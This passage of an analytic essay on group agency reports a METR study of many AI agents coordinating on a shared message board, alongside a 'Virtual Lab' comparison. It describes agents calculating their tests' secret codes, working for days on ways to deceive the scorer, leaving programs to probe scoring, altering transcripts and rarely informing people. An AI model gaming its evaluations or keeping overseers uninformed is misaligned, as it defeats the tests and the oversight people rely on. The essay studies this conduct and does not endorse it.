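The agents developed signals to avoid spoiling each other's work. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait, and "STOP" and "VETO" to tell them not to go ahead. An "owner" was the agent in charge of a shared resource. In one case, a file that a small team relied on disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the agent that had restored it.

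In another case, an agent wanted to email an outside researcher and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But the signals did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as permission. Another posted a HOLD but found that somebody had overwritten its work anyway.

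Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents adopted signatures that day and together sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

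### A puzzle that the agents investigated together

The clearest example of joint inquiry on the board concerned the agents' working environments, which sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. Early on 9 July, one agent described such a restart and asked whether others had seen one and what caused it. The answer mattered to the agents because they hoped a restart might help them pass their tests.

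An early theory was that the environments restarted when they ran out of memory. Other agents then reported restarts when they had been using very little memory, and the theory lost support. One agent thought it saw a regular pattern and predicted the next wave of restarts, but the wave didn't come on time and other agents quickly pointed this out. Later, an agent set up a program that posted to the board at regular intervals, so that the others would know when a restart had happened if the posts stopped. It had also designed the posts to help distinguish between several explanations. METR had the impression that this revealed a minor detail about the restarts, but had no time to confirm it.

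No agent could have learned much about the pattern of restarts from its own experience, so the agents depended on each other for evidence. They also gave up the memory theory when the evidence went against it, as an epistemic agent must. It is less clear that the group itself revised its judgement. The theory could have lost support only because many agents separately read the counterexamples and changed their minds, as scientists at different universities might. Some agents also trusted forecasts too readily. One agent's mistaken prediction about restarts persuaded others to hurry their experiments.

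### Members that gave up their own results

An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't observe how the scorer treated it. One agent realised that the board offered a way round this, because an agent could leave behind a program before submitting that would message the others when scoring began. An agent that did this would learn nothing itself, and could fail its own task if the program malfunctioned. Several agents tried it anyway, and one called this altruistic. The agent that had first suggested the idea removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others.

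Some coordinators told other agents to find volunteers, preferably ones with little computing budget left. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the information would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent had earlier written "We should obey collective". It eventually wrote that it would go ahead, but METR could not confirm that it did.

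These cases are the best evidence that the board gave its members a new aim. An agent that only wanted to pass its own test would have had no reason to fail it to help others. But many of the volunteers thought the scorer would reject their answers anyway. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to a risky experiment after reasoning that it probably had almost nothing to lose. METR thinks the belief about the scorer behind this reasoning was false.

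### The belief about the scorer

Soon after the board began, an agent worked out how the tests probably generated their secret codes, so any agent could calculate its own code without completing its task. Another agent later obtained its real code and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. METR believes the agents could then have received perfect scores by submitting their calculated codes.

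They didn't expect this to work. They had read the paper that introduced the tests and concluded that the scorer would check a record of everything they had done and reject any code they hadn't obtained in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

Because of this belief, agents called any agent that had already seen its calculated code "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. Hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to satisfy a judge that probably didn't exist. PHASEONE10841 also passed the belief to its successor. One of its messages mentioned the calculated codes and the strict scorer together, but METR describes a successful test only of the claim about the codes.

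The group did investigate the scorer. Coordinators wanted volunteers to find out how it ran and, if possible, to tell the board whether they had passed. On 11 July one volunteer, with technical help from several other agents, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The board could then see how scoring began, but not whether anything read the agents' records. Another volunteer then tried a more ambitious experiment, but METR could not determine how it went.

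So the group looked for evidence about the scorer, but METR's report contains no test that settled whether the belief was true. One agent could have tested it directly by openly submitting its calculated code, if the other agents could then learn whether it passed. METR didn't closely examine the agents' final submissions, so some agents may have tried this without the others hearing the result. The test would have been harder than it sounds, because the agent that submitted the code would no longer be running when its score came out.

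The agents' agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and many relied on the same paper, so they were likely to make correlated errors. A few agents unaware of the others' conclusion might have reached a different one, but newcomers learned about the strict scorer from the board almost as soon as they arrived.

### What METR could not establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR thinks the report mentions any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its findings.

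METR estimates that its records covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. It chose 100 messages at random and could trace 93 of them to the moment an agent wrote them. The agents had made small alterations to at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, and METR can't rule out larger ones that it missed.

A more serious problem is that people could read only a small part of the material. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and one reported made-up differences between two sets of data. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR worries that this made the agents on the board look more impressive and better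 coordinated than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the events it was describing, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account.

The size of the board and the existence of particular messages are fairly secure findings, because researchers could check them with simple searches. Claims about how well the agents coordinated, or why they did something, depend much more on what the AI readers selected. METR believes that the agents together reached several goals that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

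### Authority without corporate agency

In *The Hermon Moment*, Alexei Grinbaum, a researcher at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, uses METR's findings to argue that the agents had created something with authority over them. He distinguishes the message board, a place to store messages, from "the Board", the social order that the agents built by using it. Nobody set out to create the Board. It survived the departure of individual agents, it had different roles, and its members treated its demands as reasons to act.

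Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence. Agents copy each other's habits until a habit becomes a rule, and agents that arrive later follow the rule as if it came from a higher authority. For example, the agent that hesitated to restore its team's file was held back only by a rule that agents like itself had made. Grinbaum uses "authority" in a purely descriptive sense, meaning that an agent may treat a demand as a reason to act even if nobody had the right to make it. He also treats the agents' written reasoning as a record of the reasons they gave, which may differ from what caused their behaviour.

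He thinks this is more than a statistical pattern but less than corporate agency. The Board had a changing membership, no clear boundary, no single decision procedure and no institution through which anyone could hold it responsible. He compares its independence from its members to that of a queue or a market. People create a queue by standing in line, and the queue then constrains each of them, but it doesn't want or believe anything.

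Changing membership can't disqualify the Board, because companies replace their staff all the time. The lack of an institution that could be held responsible matters only if responsibility is a condition of agency. The lack of a single decision procedure is a stronger reason to disqualify the Board, because if the agents had disagreed about the scorer, nothing would have determined which view was the Board's.

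Grinbaum also explains why people easily mistake the Board for an agent. They can't follow 70,000 messages, so they retell them as a story about a character that wanted and decided things. Such stories tend to have a founding moment, like the oath two hundred fallen angels swear on Mount Hermon in an ancient Jewish text. PHASEONE10841's first message could serve as that moment, but it was a request for help with a task, and other agents had started a less popular board some hours earlier.

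### The two cases under the five positions

The next table applies the test of each position to both groups.

| Position | Virtual Lab | Message board |
|---|---|---|
| The right organisation is enough | Probably a simple agent while a project lasts, because it had predictions, a goal and a way to act. Its judgements may have been those of its principal investigator. | Doubtful as a whole, because it had shared records and aims but no way to settle on one judgement. Some small teams within it did better. |
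| A group is an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does | Yes for its choice of methods, although its roles and instructions may predict as much. | Partly. Its belief about the scorer predicts what many agents did, but so does each member's own belief. |
| Only individual minds hold beliefs | No. Only the researchers believe that the two nanobodies bind. | No. It had at most an as-if belief about the scorer. |
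| An agent must maintain itself | No. People started it, equipped it and supplied its computing. | No, although it kept records and passed on work. OpenAI supplied the agents and the computing. |
| A knower must answer for its judgements | Not by itself. Together with the researchers, it could explain and correct its claims. | No. Members answered to each other, but nobody answered for the group. |

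On List and Pettit's view, the strongest candidate for a group agent in either case may be the small team that lost its file. The team had a purpose, an owner for the file, and a rule for what to do when the owner was absent, and it used an earlier decision to guide a later one. The Board had many such teams but no way to resolve disagreements between them. A supporter of this view can therefore accept Grinbaum's conclusion about the Board and still hold that the Board contained group agents.

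The belief about the scorer is almost a natural experiment for the predictive view. Someone who knew only how the scorer worked would have expected the agents to submit their codes and finish. Instead, they kept looking for a way to deceive the scorer, as someone who ascribed the false belief to the group would have expected. But someone who ascribed the belief to each agent separately could have predicted this equally well. No member proved the belief false, so nobody knows whether the group would have changed course if one had.

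The same belief is awkward for individualists. When a company makes a mistake, individualists can usually find a person who made it. Here, presumably no person thought the scorer read the agents' records, since the people who set it up would have known that it didn't. Velasquez would have to say that nothing in the system believed anything during several days of organised work.

The board's dependence on OpenAI is most obvious in self-maintenance. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the board shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and the remaining agents couldn't start replacements. The board also fails Lewis-Martin's looser test, because its members didn't need each other to keep running. If the messages had stopped, each agent could have carried on with its own task. The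 conventions outlasted the agents. After 13 July, another set of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

The Virtual Lab does best on answerability, if the researchers count as part of it. It kept a transcript of every meeting, so the researchers could look up the agents' reasons for a decision, and they could withdraw a claim if an experiment contradicted it. On the message board, agents answered questions, apologised for false alarms and held each other to promises, which comes close to Gilbert's joint commitment. But an outsider wanting to challenge the group's view of the scorer would have had nobody to address. METR also found that the agents hardly ever considered telling people what was happening, so the people who knew how the scorer worked had no chance to correct them.
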